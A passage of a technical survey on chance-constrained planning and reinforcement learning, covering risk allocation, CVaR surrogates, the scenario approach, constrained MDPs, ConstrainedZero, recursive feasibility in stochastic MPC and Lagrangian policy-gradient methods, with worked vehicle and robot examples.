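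The effect of overestimating the risk twentyfold depends on how much room the vehicle has. The overestimate amounts to using a limit of 0.05% where 1% would do, which adds half a metre to the vehicle's margin. In open water this makes the path slightly longer, but in a passage 3 m wide it can leave no path at all. If the position error is constant, a vehicle (treated as a point) needs 1.29 m on each side to keep the total risk below 1%, so it fits. Splitting the 1% equally over two walls and 20 steps requires 1.74 m on each side, so the planner would report that the passage is closed.

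The 2015 method assumed linear motion and normally distributed errors. A follow-up, *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016), extended the simulation to non-linear motion. The extended method took under two seconds to estimate a 0.4% collision risk for an aeroplane manoeuvre that lasts 13 seconds.

### Left or right of the obstacle

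A set of plans is convex if the average of any two plans in the set is also in it. Obstacles make the set of safe plans non-convex. A path to the left of a tree and a path to the right may both be safe, but their average runs into the tree. A method that improves a plan through small changes can therefore find the best path on the left and never discover a better one on the right.

To avoid a rectangular obstacle, the vehicle has to be beyond at least one of the obstacle's four sides at every step. With ten steps, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to choose the sides. Mixed-integer methods represent each choice with a variable for each side that is either 0 or 1. A value of 1 enforces the constraint for that side, and a value of 0 relaxes the constraint so much that it always holds.

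Branch and bound usually avoids most of the combinations. The solver chooses a side of the obstacle for each of the first few steps and ignores the obstacle in the rest. If the minimum cost of this easier problem is higher than the cost of a complete plan already found, the solver discards every combination that starts with those choices. Ono and colleagues speed up these checks by giving every constraint the full violation limit instead of a share. A real split gives each constraint no more than that, so the check never overestimates the minimum cost and remains valid. This also fixes the margins, so the solver doesn't have to work out a split for these checks.

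In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) let the solver choose which side of each obstacle to stay on, how to split the risk and how to correct for disturbances, all together. The safety margin is the spread of the errors multiplied by a quantile. The correction rule determines the spread and the share of risk determines the quantile, so the margin is a product of two unknowns, which is not convex. They therefore limit the solver to 125 ready-made correction rules and replace the quantile with a conservative convex formula. With one obstacle and ten steps, the fastest version averaged 0.35 seconds, while solving separately for each rule took 224 seconds.

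Chance constraints can be non-convex even without obstacles. Suppose a vehicle has to wait in a lane 10 m long. There is a 1% chance that a lorry will block everything beyond 3 m and a separate 1% chance that it will block everything before 7 m. Under a 1% limit, the vehicle may wait at 2 m or at 8 m, because only one event would block each position. It may not wait at 5 m, where either event would block it and the risk is 2%.

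Geng and Xie write that chance-constrained problems are hard in general because the set of allowed plans may not be convex and because even calculating one plan's violation probability can be intractable. They cite a proof that no fast method can guarantee an objective value within any fixed multiple of the best, unless all NP-complete problems also have fast methods. One of the few easy cases is a single linear constraint with normally distributed errors and a limit of at most 50% on the violation probability, as in the wall example.

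### Replacing the quantile with a tail average

One response is to replace the chance constraint with a stricter convex one. Let the loss be how far beyond the wall the vehicle ends up, negative if it stays clear. A 1% chance constraint allows at most 1% of runs to end in a collision, so the smallest of the worst 1% of losses must be at most 0. The convex version requires the average of those losses, their CVaR, to be at most 0. The average is at least as large as the smallest, so any plan that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint.

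For the vehicle, this raises the margin from 1.16 m to 1.33 m and lowers the true risk to about 0.4%. With a limit of one in a million, the margin rises from 2.38 m to 2.47 m, an increase of 4% instead of 15%. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, prove more generally that the relative loss from using CVaR or Boole's inequality disappears as the limit approaches zero, provided extreme errors are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution. If the errors have heavy tails, both methods' solutions remain worse than the optimum by a constant factor. For CVaR, Deo and Murthy recover most of the loss by gradually scaling back the cautious solution, much as the vehicle's margin could be reduced from 1.33 m towards 1.16 m.

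Laguel, Malick and Van Ackooij (2021), in *Chance constrained problems*, keep the original constraint. They use a convex function that reaches its minimum, the CVaR, at the quantile, and require that quantile to be at most 0. This is equivalent to the chance constraint, so the problem is still non-convex, but they can approximate it with a difference of two convex functions, for which specialised methods exist.

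### Planning from samples

A planner can also work from samples, either from a simulator or from past measurements, instead of a formula for the probability. With too few samples, the chosen path can be riskier than allowed. In the underwater test, the planner used 20 simulated runs and found a path that suited those runs, but its true risk was 8.5%, above the permitted 5%.

The scenario approach avoids this by using more samples and allowing no violations among them. The planner draws N samples of everything uncertain and finds the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If

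N ≥ (2/δ) × (ln(1/β) + n)

then the plan's violation probability is at most δ, with confidence 1 − β. Here n is the number of quantities the planner has to choose, and β is the chance of drawing such an unrepresentative set of samples that the plan breaks the limit. With a limit of 1%, a β of one in a million and 10 decision variables, N is 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,800 samples. Reducing β to one in a billion adds only about 1,400 more, but reducing the limit to 0.1% multiplies the number by ten.

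This works because only a few samples determine the plan. In a convex problem with n variables, the planner could delete all but at most n of the samples without changing the best plan. A newly drawn sample can violate the plan only if it would be one of the few that determine the plan for the enlarged set. All N + 1 samples are equally likely to be among those few, so the probability of a violation is at most n/(N + 1), which is about 0.2% in the example. The formula requires more samples than this average probability suggests because it also has to cover unlucky draws.

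The guarantee holds for any error distribution, provided the samples are independent and come from the same distribution the vehicle will meet in use. Each sample's constraints must also be convex in the plan, and some plan must satisfy them all. Because of the convexity requirement, a planner facing an obstacle would have to choose which side to pass before applying the formula.

For joint constraints, the scenario approach has an advantage over Boole's inequality because each sample can be a complete simulated run, so a run with 20 violations counts only once. But the optimization problem is larger. A path of 20 steps with two controls per step has 40 decision variables, which raises the number of samples needed to about 10,800, and each sample adds constraints for all 20 steps.

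### Limits of one in a million

Many engineers need limits much smaller than 1%. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026) write in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* that critical structures must have failure probabilities below one in 10,000. They calculate that a problem with a single variable requires 7,992 samples to meet a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, a limit of one in a million requires about 8 million samples.

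With fewer samples, a planner can easily mistake a risky plan for a safe one. If the limit is 0.01% and a plan's true risk is 0.05%, there is a 61% chance that 1,000 samples will include no violations. In a transport example with 1,000 samples, Deo and Murthy chose the cheapest plan whose share of violations in the samples met each target. For every target stricter than 1%, the chosen plan's true risk was well above the target, and it was never below 0.1%. They point out that without some assumption about extreme errors, no method can use N samples to identify a plan whose risk is below about 1/N.

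Both papers therefore make an assumption about how quickly the probability falls as errors grow. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an error larger than d is roughly proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). Multiplying the margin by √2 doubles the exponent and so roughly squares the probability. By this approximation, if a margin fails once in 1,000 runs, one √2 times as large would fail about once in a million. For the vehicle, the larger margin would be 2.19 m, and the true risk would be about six in a million.

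Deo and Murthy prove that the best plans and their costs grow at a predictable rate as the limit on the chance of failure shrinks. The rate depends mainly on the uncertain quantities' individual distributions and hardly on how the quantities are related, which is much harder to estimate from data. A planner can therefore solve the problem at a moderate limit, where it has enough samples, and extend the solution to stricter limits. The extended plans have nearly the lowest risk possible for their cost.

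Choi and colleagues build the scaling into the scenario approach. In the wall example, the planner would draw random errors, take the largest, and stay s times that distance from the wall. For normal errors and s = √2, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/√δ instead of 1/δ. With 7,992 samples, there is a 95% chance that √2 times the largest error is at least 2.38 m, the smallest distance that meets a limit of one in a million. This is about a thousandth of the samples that the standard formula requires.

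The saving depends on knowing how likely errors are at distances where the planner has few or no samples. If the errors followed an exponential distribution instead of a normal one, multiplying the margin by √2 would reduce the probability much less, and the same procedure could guarantee only that the risk is at most about 14 in a million. Choi and colleagues' method can adjust for this if the planner knows or can estimate how fast the tail falls. Their theory doesn't cover distributions in which the probability falls only as a power of the distance. It also requires the limit on the chance of failure to be small enough, and their guarantee doesn't specify how small that is.

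## Limits on policies that react and replan

A vehicle that measures its position on the way and corrects its course can use smaller margins than one that follows a fixed path. But its later actions depend on earlier events, so the chance constraint has to cover a whole policy instead of one path.

### Turning the limit into a cost

A joint chance constraint doesn't fit step-by-step planning directly, because a run with five violations counts the same as a run with one. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to solve this by augmenting the state. The planner can add a flag to the state that switches from 0 to 1 at the first violation and never switches back, or it can merge all unsafe states into one that the agent can't leave. Either way, the final state shows whether a violation occurred. If the agent then receives a penalty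 of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected penalty is the violation probability, and the planning problem becomes a constrained MDP.

Xu and Mannor use the same approach to require a minimum probability of reaching the target. The state includes the running total, and the agent receives two rewards at the end of the run: the total itself, and 1 if the total has reached the target. The planner maximises the mean of the first reward while keeping the mean of the second at or above the required probability.

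Linear programming can solve a constrained MDP. The unknowns are the probabilities y_t(s, a) that the agent is in augmented state s at time t and takes action a. They have to be consistent from one step to the next:

Σ over a of y_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) × y_t(s, a)

The expected return and the violation probability are both weighted sums of the unknowns y_t(s, a), so the problem is linear. The planner recovers the policy by dividing each y_t(s, a) by the total for that state and time, which gives the probability of choosing action a there. Xu and Mannor point out that the problem is still NP-hard, since even checking whether any policy meets the constraint requires solving the target problem.

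These methods require a model of the process. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) covers planners who have only records of past decisions, such as a maintenance team with a budget of crew-hours. Kim and Jang estimate the distribution of total cost for each complete strategy on a short list, discard the strategies too likely to exceed the budget, and choose the one with the best outcome from the rest. In one set, every strategy's mean cost was within the budget, but several had more than a 20% chance of exceeding it.

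### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Randomising can raise the expected return under a chance constraint, though it can't help under the target objective. With a 1% limit on broken vials, the hospital robot has to keep to the corridors if it always takes the same route. If it instead chooses the yard at random in 20% of runs, it breaks a vial in 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1% of runs, and its expected return rises from 62 to 0.2 × 71 + 0.8 × 62 = 63.8.

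Planners often solve a constrained MDP by penalizing violations and adjusting the penalty until the violation probability meets the limit. In this example, the yard is better when the penalty is below 360 points per violation and the corridors are better when it is above 360, so no penalty leads the planner to a policy with a risk of exactly 1%. Schmid and colleagues therefore approximate the critical penalty by bisection, then mix the policies found on either side of it.

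With a single chance constraint, the linear program has an optimal solution that randomises between only two actions, in at most one augmented state at one time step. Shen and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, where the agent tosses a biased coin in each state to choose between two candidate actions. The actions and the bias depend on the state. They prove that some policy of this kind is optimal, so a learning algorithm needs to find only two actions and one probability for each state, even if infinitely many actions are available.

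The 1% limit holds only before the coin toss. If the toss sends the robot through the yard, it sets off with a 3% risk. That may be acceptable for vials, where the hospital cares about the number of breakages over a year, but it would be hard to justify to a passenger. A designer can rule out randomising, but this would lower the expected return by 1.8 points here. The planner would also have to choose among deterministic policies, for which an ordinary linear program is not enough.

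### Giving up on purpose

The standard objective averages the cost over all runs, including failures. If failing is cheap, the best policy may fail on purpose as often as the limit allows. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that has 15 steps to reach a target without entering an unsafe area. It has to succeed at least 60% of the time while moving as little as possible. Under the standard objective, the robot often stayed near its starting point and made no serious attempt at the delivery. The table compares its average costs with those of a policy optimised only for the cost of successful runs:

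| Layout | Failed runs, standard | Successful runs, standard | Failed runs, new objective | Successful runs, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a gap | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Scattered obstacles | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

The standard policy's failed runs had almost no cost because the robot hardly moved. Under the new objective, the robot failed only when it took a risky shortcut and hit something, and its successful runs had lower costs.

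Leaving failed runs out of the average would create another bad incentive, because the robot could lower its average cost by crashing whenever a run's cost grew high. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the planner disregard high-cost runs. A disregarded run adds nothing to the cost but doesn't count towards the required 60% either, so the robot gains nothing by making it fail. The state has to include the cost so far, which gave about 560,000 augmented states. Solving the problem took 80 to 110 seconds for each price.

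Whether the new objective is better depends on the consequences of a violation. If an office reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a few summer days, the energy saved is a real benefit and should count, as it does under the standard objective. The new objective is better suited to cases like an aircraft crash, where the unburned fuel is not a benefit. But it also ignores real costs incurred in failed runs. In the zigzag layout, the average cost over all runs rose from 8.47 to 10.16 under the new objective.

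### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only noisy signals of the state and keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. A planner can treat the belief as the state and apply a chance constraint to it. The execution risk of a policy is the probability, given the current belief, that the agent will violate the constraint at any time from now until the end of the run. If p is the risk of the current step and p′ is the execution risk from the next step on, then

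execution risk = p + (1 − p) × p′

This formula assumes that surviving the current step reveals nothing about later risks. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of having faulty brakes, which would fail at every stop. Over two stops, the formula gives a risk of 1.99% if the belief that the brakes are faulty stays at 1%, but the true risk is 1%. An exact calculation would update that belief after the first successful stop.

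Earlier planners estimated execution risk with long simulations or rules designed for each problem. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a neural network to estimate it. The method extends a planner modelled on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go through self-play. The network takes a summary of the belief and estimates the expected return, the most promising actions and the probability of failure. The agent generates training data over many runs, and the algorithm labels each step according to whether the agent failed at that step or later.

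Before each action, the agent also searches a tree of possible futures. For every action in the tree, the search keeps a running average of the return and of the execution risk, with the network supplying estimates where the search stops. It then explores the most promising actions whose risk is within the limit.

A fixed limit can cause trouble here, because at some beliefs every action tried so far may appear too risky. ConstrainedZero therefore gives each belief an adjustable limit Δ, which starts at the designer's limit Δ₀. After each new risk estimate, the algorithm changes it:

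- If the estimate is above Δ, Δ rises by η × (1 − Δ₀).
- Otherwise, Δ falls by η × Δ₀.

The constant η sets the size of each change in Δ. With Δ₀ = 1%, one rise cancels 99 falls, so Δ tends to settle where about 1% of the estimates lie above it. The algorithm also keeps Δ within the range of the estimates, so that at least one action always qualifies, and it never applies a limit stricter than Δ₀.

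Moss and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In one, an agent on a line has to stop at the origin but can see its position clearly only near a light some distance away. In another, an aircraft has to avoid a second aircraft by climbing or descending. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground, and any leak counts as a failure. The failure rates over 100 runs were:

| Task | Limit | ConstrainedZero | Same method with a fixed limit | Tree search without the network |
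|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the origin | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Aircraft | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

The fixed limit led to more failures, even though the adjustable limit is never stricter. One likely reason is that actions above the limit score zero in the search, so when every action is above it, a slightly risky action scores the same as a disastrous one. In the first task, tree search without the network was as safe as ConstrainedZero, but its average return was 1.9, compared with 13.1 for ConstrainedZero. Moss and colleagues also ran the original planner with failure penalties between 10 and 1,000. ConstrainedZero balanced safety and return better than any of these versions, without requiring a penalty to be tuned.

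The evidence for the 1% limits is weak, because one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. The mathematical guarantee for the adjustment rule, adaptive conformal inference, covers how often the risk estimates exceed Δ, not how often the agent fails. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the actual safety level may differ from the target when the planner relies on approximations.

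### A limit that renews itself

A strict limit on the risk at each step can still allow a high risk over the whole run. For example, a 1% risk of failure at each of 100 independent steps gives a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Replanning can cause the same problem even when every plan respects a joint limit. In model predictive control, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, measures the new state and plans again. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a racing car that approaches two sharp bends with a 10% limit on the risk of crashing. The car has a 10% chance of crashing in the first bend at 100 mph and a 10% chance of crashing in the second at 90 mph, but both bends are safe at 70 mph.

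The controller first plans to take the bends at 100 and 70 mph, which uses the whole 10%. If the car survives the first bend, the controller plans again with a fresh 10% limit and takes the second bend at 90 mph. Each plan stays within the limit, but the total risk of a crash is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen even if each plan gets only a share of the total limit, in proportion to the number of steps it covers, because every plan's risk may fall entirely in its first step. If each plan covers N steps, the total risk can be up to N times the intended limit. In a 100-step run with a 1% limit and plans that cover 10 steps, each plan may have a risk of 0.1%, and the risk of the whole run can reach about 9.5%.

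ConstrainedZero also starts with a fresh limit at every new belief, but its network learns from complete runs in which the agent replanned in the same way, so an accurate risk estimate would already include later replanning. If the agent usually went on to take the second bend at 90 mph, such a network would estimate a 19% risk for driving at 100 mph at the first bend.

### When no plan meets the limit

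Replanning also raises the question of what the controller should do if it finds no acceptable plan. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Knaup and Tsiotras, 2024) defines recursive feasibility as a guarantee that the planning problem will have a solution at every time step. The usual proof starts from a valid plan at the current step and builds one for the next step by dropping the action already taken and adding a new one at the end. To ensure that a suitable last action exists, designers require every plan to end in a region where a simple backup rule can keep the system.

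If disturbances have a maximum size, the designer can choose margins large enough for the worst case. Normally distributed disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so one will eventually push the system out of the region where valid plans exist, however wide the margins are.

Suppose a vehicle passing a wall must keep the risk of hitting it at the next step to 1% or less. Each step adds a position error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the vehicle can move at most 0.5 m away from the wall per step. It therefore plans to be 1.16 m from the wall. If a gust leaves it only 0.2 m away, the best it can plan for the next step is 0.7 m, where the risk is 8%. No plan meets the limit, so a controller that requires one cannot produce a command. This happens whenever the vehicle ends up less than 0.66 m from the wall, which has a probability of about 16% after a single step.

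### Keeping the promise made at the start

One repair leaves the measured position out of the constraints. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called indirect feedback, for systems with linear dynamics. It divides the state into a predicted part and an error. A fixed correction rule handles the error, so the error's distribution doesn't depend on the plan, and the designer can calculate the necessary margins in advance. At each step, the controller continues the prediction from its last plan and checks the margins against that prediction. It uses the measured position only to choose the plan with the best objective value and to apply the correction rule. After the gust, the vehicle's predicted position would still be 1.16 m from the wall, so a valid plan would exist.

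The resulting guarantee is that, across all runs from the same starting point, the proportion in violation at any given time step is at most the limit. Schießl and colleagues tested this in 15,000 simulated runs of a voltage converter that was allowed to exceed a threshold in up to 40% of runs at each step, and it stayed within that limit throughout. But the guarantee covers each time step separately, so even a 1% limit could allow a violation in most runs of 100 steps.

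Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object that a low chance of a puncture, calculated before a journey, does not help a driver who already has a flat tyre. They also find it inconsistent that such controllers would reject a dangerous state at the start of a run but accept the same state later. The objection is somewhat unfair to indirect feedback, since the correction rule still steers the vehicle away from the wall, but the constraints do not account for the 8% risk the vehicle now faces.

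### Relaxing the limit when necessary

Fiacchini and colleagues start every plan from the measured state. If no plan meets the constraints, they enlarge the permitted region by the smallest factor that makes one possible, using a heavy penalty to discourage further enlargement. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected enlargement shrinks over time until the original limits apply again.

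One test of the method used a simulated object with limits on its position, its speed and the force applied to it, and allowed a 10% chance of violation. The object started at the edge of the permitted region, where a standard controller found no valid plan. With no limit on the first force in each plan, the object met the position and speed limits at every later step in all 1,000 runs, but the controller exceeded the force limit early in the runs. With a strict limit on the first force, the object took longer to recover. Under the first plan, its calculated chance of meeting the position and speed limits at step 3 was 99%, but it met them at that step in none of the 1,000 runs. By step 5, it met them in 97% of runs.

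The prediction failed because the strict force limit applied only to the first action of each plan. Each plan therefore relied on large later forces that the controller could not use when it replanned. Fiacchini and colleagues call their predictions reasonably accurate, which is fair for most steps but not for this one.

From another starting point, where both controllers could find a plan, the new method's average cost was 23% lower than the standard one's. Far from the limits, the two performed almost identically. The drawback of relaxation is that the original limit no longer holds when the danger is greatest, because that is when the controller enlarges the region.

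*Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the required probability instead of the region, and still keeps the guarantee made at the start. Before replanning, the controller calculates how likely the old plan is to meet each constraint, given what has happened so far. The new plan must be at least as likely to meet each one. A valid plan always exists, because the controller can continue with the old one.

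Suppose the first plan has a 95% chance of meeting a constraint at step 10. After the first step, this chance is 99% if the wind was favourable and 91% if it wasn't, and both are equally likely. The new plan must reach at least 99% in the first case and 91% in the second, which keeps the overall probability at 95% or more. The controller can therefore exceed the original 5% violation limit after an unfavourable wind, but it can't take new risks after a favourable one. This rule would prevent the racing car's second gamble. After the first bend, the old plan is certain to succeed at 70 mph, so the new plan must be certain to succeed as well.

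If the old plan is now certain to violate a constraint, the rule lowers the required probability of satisfying it to zero, so the new plan can ignore that constraint. The controller then acts to avoid the violation only if doing so lowers the value of its cost function.

### A risk budget with an emergency stop

Another repair is to switch to a backup plan whenever the controller finds no valid one. Bartos and colleagues point out that such recovery methods often lose the guarantee on violations, because the backup plan may itself break the constraint. Huang and colleagues avoid this by counting the risk of the backup plan in advance. Their goal is to keep the probability of a collision in the first T steps within

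ρ₀ + δ × T

where ρ₀ is a fixed allowance for the task and δ is an additional allowance per step. The controller starts with a budget of ρ₀. A plan is valid only if the budget covers its estimated collision risk plus the risk of an emergency stop at each step. After choosing an action, the controller subtracts the collision risk at the next step and the risk of an emergency stop from there, then adds δ. If it finds no valid plan, it stops the vehicle. The racing car would use its whole 10% budget in the first bend and have nothing left for the second.

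The method assumes that the vehicle can always brake to a halt and is safe once stopped, so it doesn't count collisions in which another driver hits the stationary vehicle. It also relies on a correct model of how other drivers behave.

Huang and colleagues simulated a driverless vehicle at a junction where another vehicle was turning. The collision limit was 1%, and they ran each method 1,000 times:

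| Method | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no replanning | 0.7% | 24.7 |
| Replanning with a renewed limit | 0.1% | 24.2 |
| The same, with optimistic forecasts | 1.5% | 23.9 |
| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.0 |

Replanning with a renewed limit was very safe here, although in theory its total risk can be many times the limit. The junction involved only one risky moment, so the controller could use the permitted risk only once. Its forecasts also ignored the vehicle's later observations, which made them too cautious. The method with optimistic forecasts, which assumed the most likely later observations, had a collision rate of 1.5%. This is above the limit, but a method with a true rate of 1% would have 15 or more collisions in 1,000 runs about 8% of the time. The results don't prove that optimistic forecasting breaks the limit, or that the risk budget keeps to it.

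In a harder simulation with two other vehicles, the limit was one collision in a million runs. None of the methods had a collision in 1,000 runs, which is far too few to test such a limit. The risk budget reduced the average cost by 9.6% compared with the renewed limit.

Huang and colleagues also ran the method on a real 12-tonne truck, with simulated vehicles as obstacles. The initial risk budget was one in 100,000, and each step added one in a million. The truck replanned 20 times a second. If each replanning counts as a step, these additions would allow a collision risk of up to about 7% over an hour of driving.

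## Learning a policy under a chance constraint

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate how often a policy will violate the constraint. A reinforcement-learning agent has to estimate this frequency from its own runs and work out how to change the policy to reduce it. A single run gives little help, because the violation indicator is either 0 or 1 and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Shifting a vehicle's path by a centimetre, for example, changes its journey time slightly but usually leaves the indicator unchanged. Violations are also rare, and if they occur in 1% of runs, a batch of 100 runs contains none 37% of the time.

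### The gradient of a violation probability

Learning algorithms get around the missing derivative by differentiating the probability of each run instead of its outcome. Let θ be an adjustable parameter of a randomised policy. The probability of a run ω with states s_0, s_1, … and actions a_0, a_1, … is

P_θ(ω) = P(s_0) × product over t of π_θ(a_t | s_t) × P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Only the policy's factors depend on θ. The derivative of a positive function equals the function times the derivative of its logarithm, so

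∇P_θ(ω) = P_θ(ω) × Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Let χ be 1 if a run includes a violation and 0 otherwise. The violation probability q(θ) is the sum of P_θ(ω) × χ(ω) over all runs, and therefore

∇q(θ) = E[χ × Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

The unknown transition probabilities do not appear in this likelihood-ratio gradient, so the agent can estimate it by averaging the expression in brackets over its runs. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* had already derived a gradient for chance-constrained problems when Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, presented a version of the likelihood-ratio gradient as the first explicit gradient for probabilistic constraints.

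Suppose the hospital robot again takes the yard with probability θ = 0.2 and the corridors otherwise. Its breakage rates are 3% in the yard and 0.5% in the corridors, so the true derivative is 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025. A breakage in the yard contributes 1/0.2 = 5 to the estimate, one in the corridors contributes −1/0.8 = −1.25, and a run without a breakage contributes nothing. The average is correct, at 0.006 × 5 − 0.004 × 1.25 = 0.025, but the standard deviation is 0.39, about 16 times as large. After 100 runs, the estimate is zero 37% of the time and has the wrong sign 18% of the time.

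In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the same three researchers differentiate the probability of staying safe, which means averaging over safe runs instead of violations. They also replace the outcome of the rest of the run with a prediction from a critic, a separately trained function that estimates the chance of staying safe after each action. The robot example shows how much these choices matter:

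| Estimate based on | Variance | Runs for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs | 6.09 | 975,000 |
| Safe runs, perfect critic | 5.94 | 951,000 |
| Violations | 0.156 | 25,000 |
| Violations, perfect critic | 0.0039 | 625 |

The two versions' averages differ only in sign, but in the version that counts safe runs, 99% of runs contribute large numbers that nearly cancel. A perfect critic would also need the 3% and the 0.5%, which a real critic has to estimate from the same rare breakages. Chen and colleagues prove that their critic lowers the variance for a simplified expression without the ∇ log π terms, but they call the full claim an intuition. In their navigation test, the critic made training faster and steadier.

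### Failure as a second cost

An early method avoids gradients. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, let the run end with a cost of 1 when the agent enters an error state. The agent can then learn the probability of failure by Q-learning, just as it learns the expected return. In each state it chooses the action with the highest

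w × expected return − probability of failure

The weight w starts at 0, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can find, which also shows whether the limit is achievable. The algorithm then raises w in small steps until the estimated risk from some starting state exceeds the limit.

The first test used a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, where 21% of moves went in the wrong direction. From each of the remaining squares, the probability of failure could be at most 13%. The policy with the highest return exceeded this limit from two squares, while the learned policy stayed within it from all of them.

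Geibel and Wysotzki describe the method as heuristic. It searches only deterministic policies, and they can guarantee that learning converges for a given w only in special cases, chiefly when return and risk have the same discount factor. Discounting the risk would help, but the result would no longer be a probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error 20 steps ahead would count only 12% as much as an immediate one. They therefore suggest learning with the discounted risk but checking the undiscounted risk against the limit. Even then, the limit holds only if the risk estimates are accurate.

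### A penalty that adjusts itself

Most later methods subtract λ × q(θ) from the expected return and adjust the penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured violation rate − δ))

Here η is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it is safer than necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that the violation probability, averaged over all policies produced during training, is eventually at most δ.

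This doesn't guarantee that the last policy meets the limit. For the hospital robot with a 1% limit, the penalty would hover around the critical value of 360 while the policy switched between the yard and the corridors. The average risk could be exactly 1%, but a designer who stopped training at the wrong moment would get the yard policy, with a risk of 3%. The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy before each change in λ, but in the experiments it takes only one gradient step.

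In one experiment, a simulated spacecraft had to land without ever exceeding a speed limit, and the violation limit was 5%. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each policy in 200 landings:

| Method | Average violation rate |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 15.7% |
| Limit on the average number of unsafe steps | 11.0% |
| Chance constraint, gradient from safe runs | 6.7% |
| Chance constraint, gradient with a critic | 4.7% |

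Only the critic version met the limit on average, and an average of 4.7% leaves room for individual policies above 5%.

The multiplier can also make a policy too cautious. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a controller that reacts to the sum of past errors, which tends to overshoot. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and an early policy fails in half of its runs. With η = 1, one update adds 0.499 to λ. The violation rate can't fall below zero, so λ can decrease by at most 0.001 per update, and reversing that increase takes 499 updates without a violation.

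The penalty can instead be proportional to the current excess over the limit. This penalty reacts immediately but disappears as the policy reaches the limit, so the policy tends to settle slightly above it. Peng and colleagues add this penalty to the accumulated penalty λ, and slow or stop the accumulation while the excess is large. This reduced both oscillation and excessive caution in their car-following simulation, but the designer has to choose the thresholds at which accumulation slows or stops.

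### Smoothing the step

If the agent has a model of its surroundings, it can differentiate the outcome itself after replacing the step-shaped indicator with a smooth curve. Peng and colleagues use

φ(z) = (1 + b₁τ) / (1 + b₂τ × e^(−z/τ))

where z is the vehicle's distance from the edge of the safe region, negative if it is outside. They multiply the values of φ along a run, which gives roughly 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. The constant τ sets the sharpness. With b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.4, a vehicle 10 cm beyond the edge (z = −0.1) counts as 99% safe if τ is 0.1 and as 1% safe if τ is 0.01. A sharper curve is more accurate, but its slope is large only near the edge, so fewer runs affect the gradient.

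As τ approaches zero, the gradient of the smooth version approaches the true gradient under mild conditions. But at any fixed τ, φ lies above the indicator of safety, so it overstates how safe the policy is. Limiting the smooth version would not guarantee that the policy meets the true constraint, so Peng and colleagues use it only to calculate gradients. Their method learned at least five times faster than a popular model-free method.

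To guarantee a limit, the curve has to lie above the indicator of a violation instead. If its average is at most δ, the violation probability is too. The simplest such curve is a straight line. For a total cost C that is never negative and a threshold d, C/d is above 1 whenever C exceeds d, so

P(C > d) ≤ E(C)/d

An average cost of at most δ × d therefore enforces the chance constraint, but it can be far too strict. With d = 10 and δ = 5%, the average cost must not exceed 0.5, which rules out a policy that always costs 1, even though that policy never comes near the threshold. A CVaR constraint corresponds to a bent line, which follows the step more closely. In process control, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) also replaces the probabilistic constraint with surrogate constraints before applying policy gradients. All such guarantees depend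 on the learned policy meeting the surrogate constraint, which the agent can judge only from samples.

### Limiting a quantile of the cost

The indicator discards information because it treats a run that barely exceeds the cost threshold the same as one that exceeds it tenfold. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) keeps more of this information by limiting the equivalent quantile of the total cost. For a violation limit of 10%, this is the 90% quantile.

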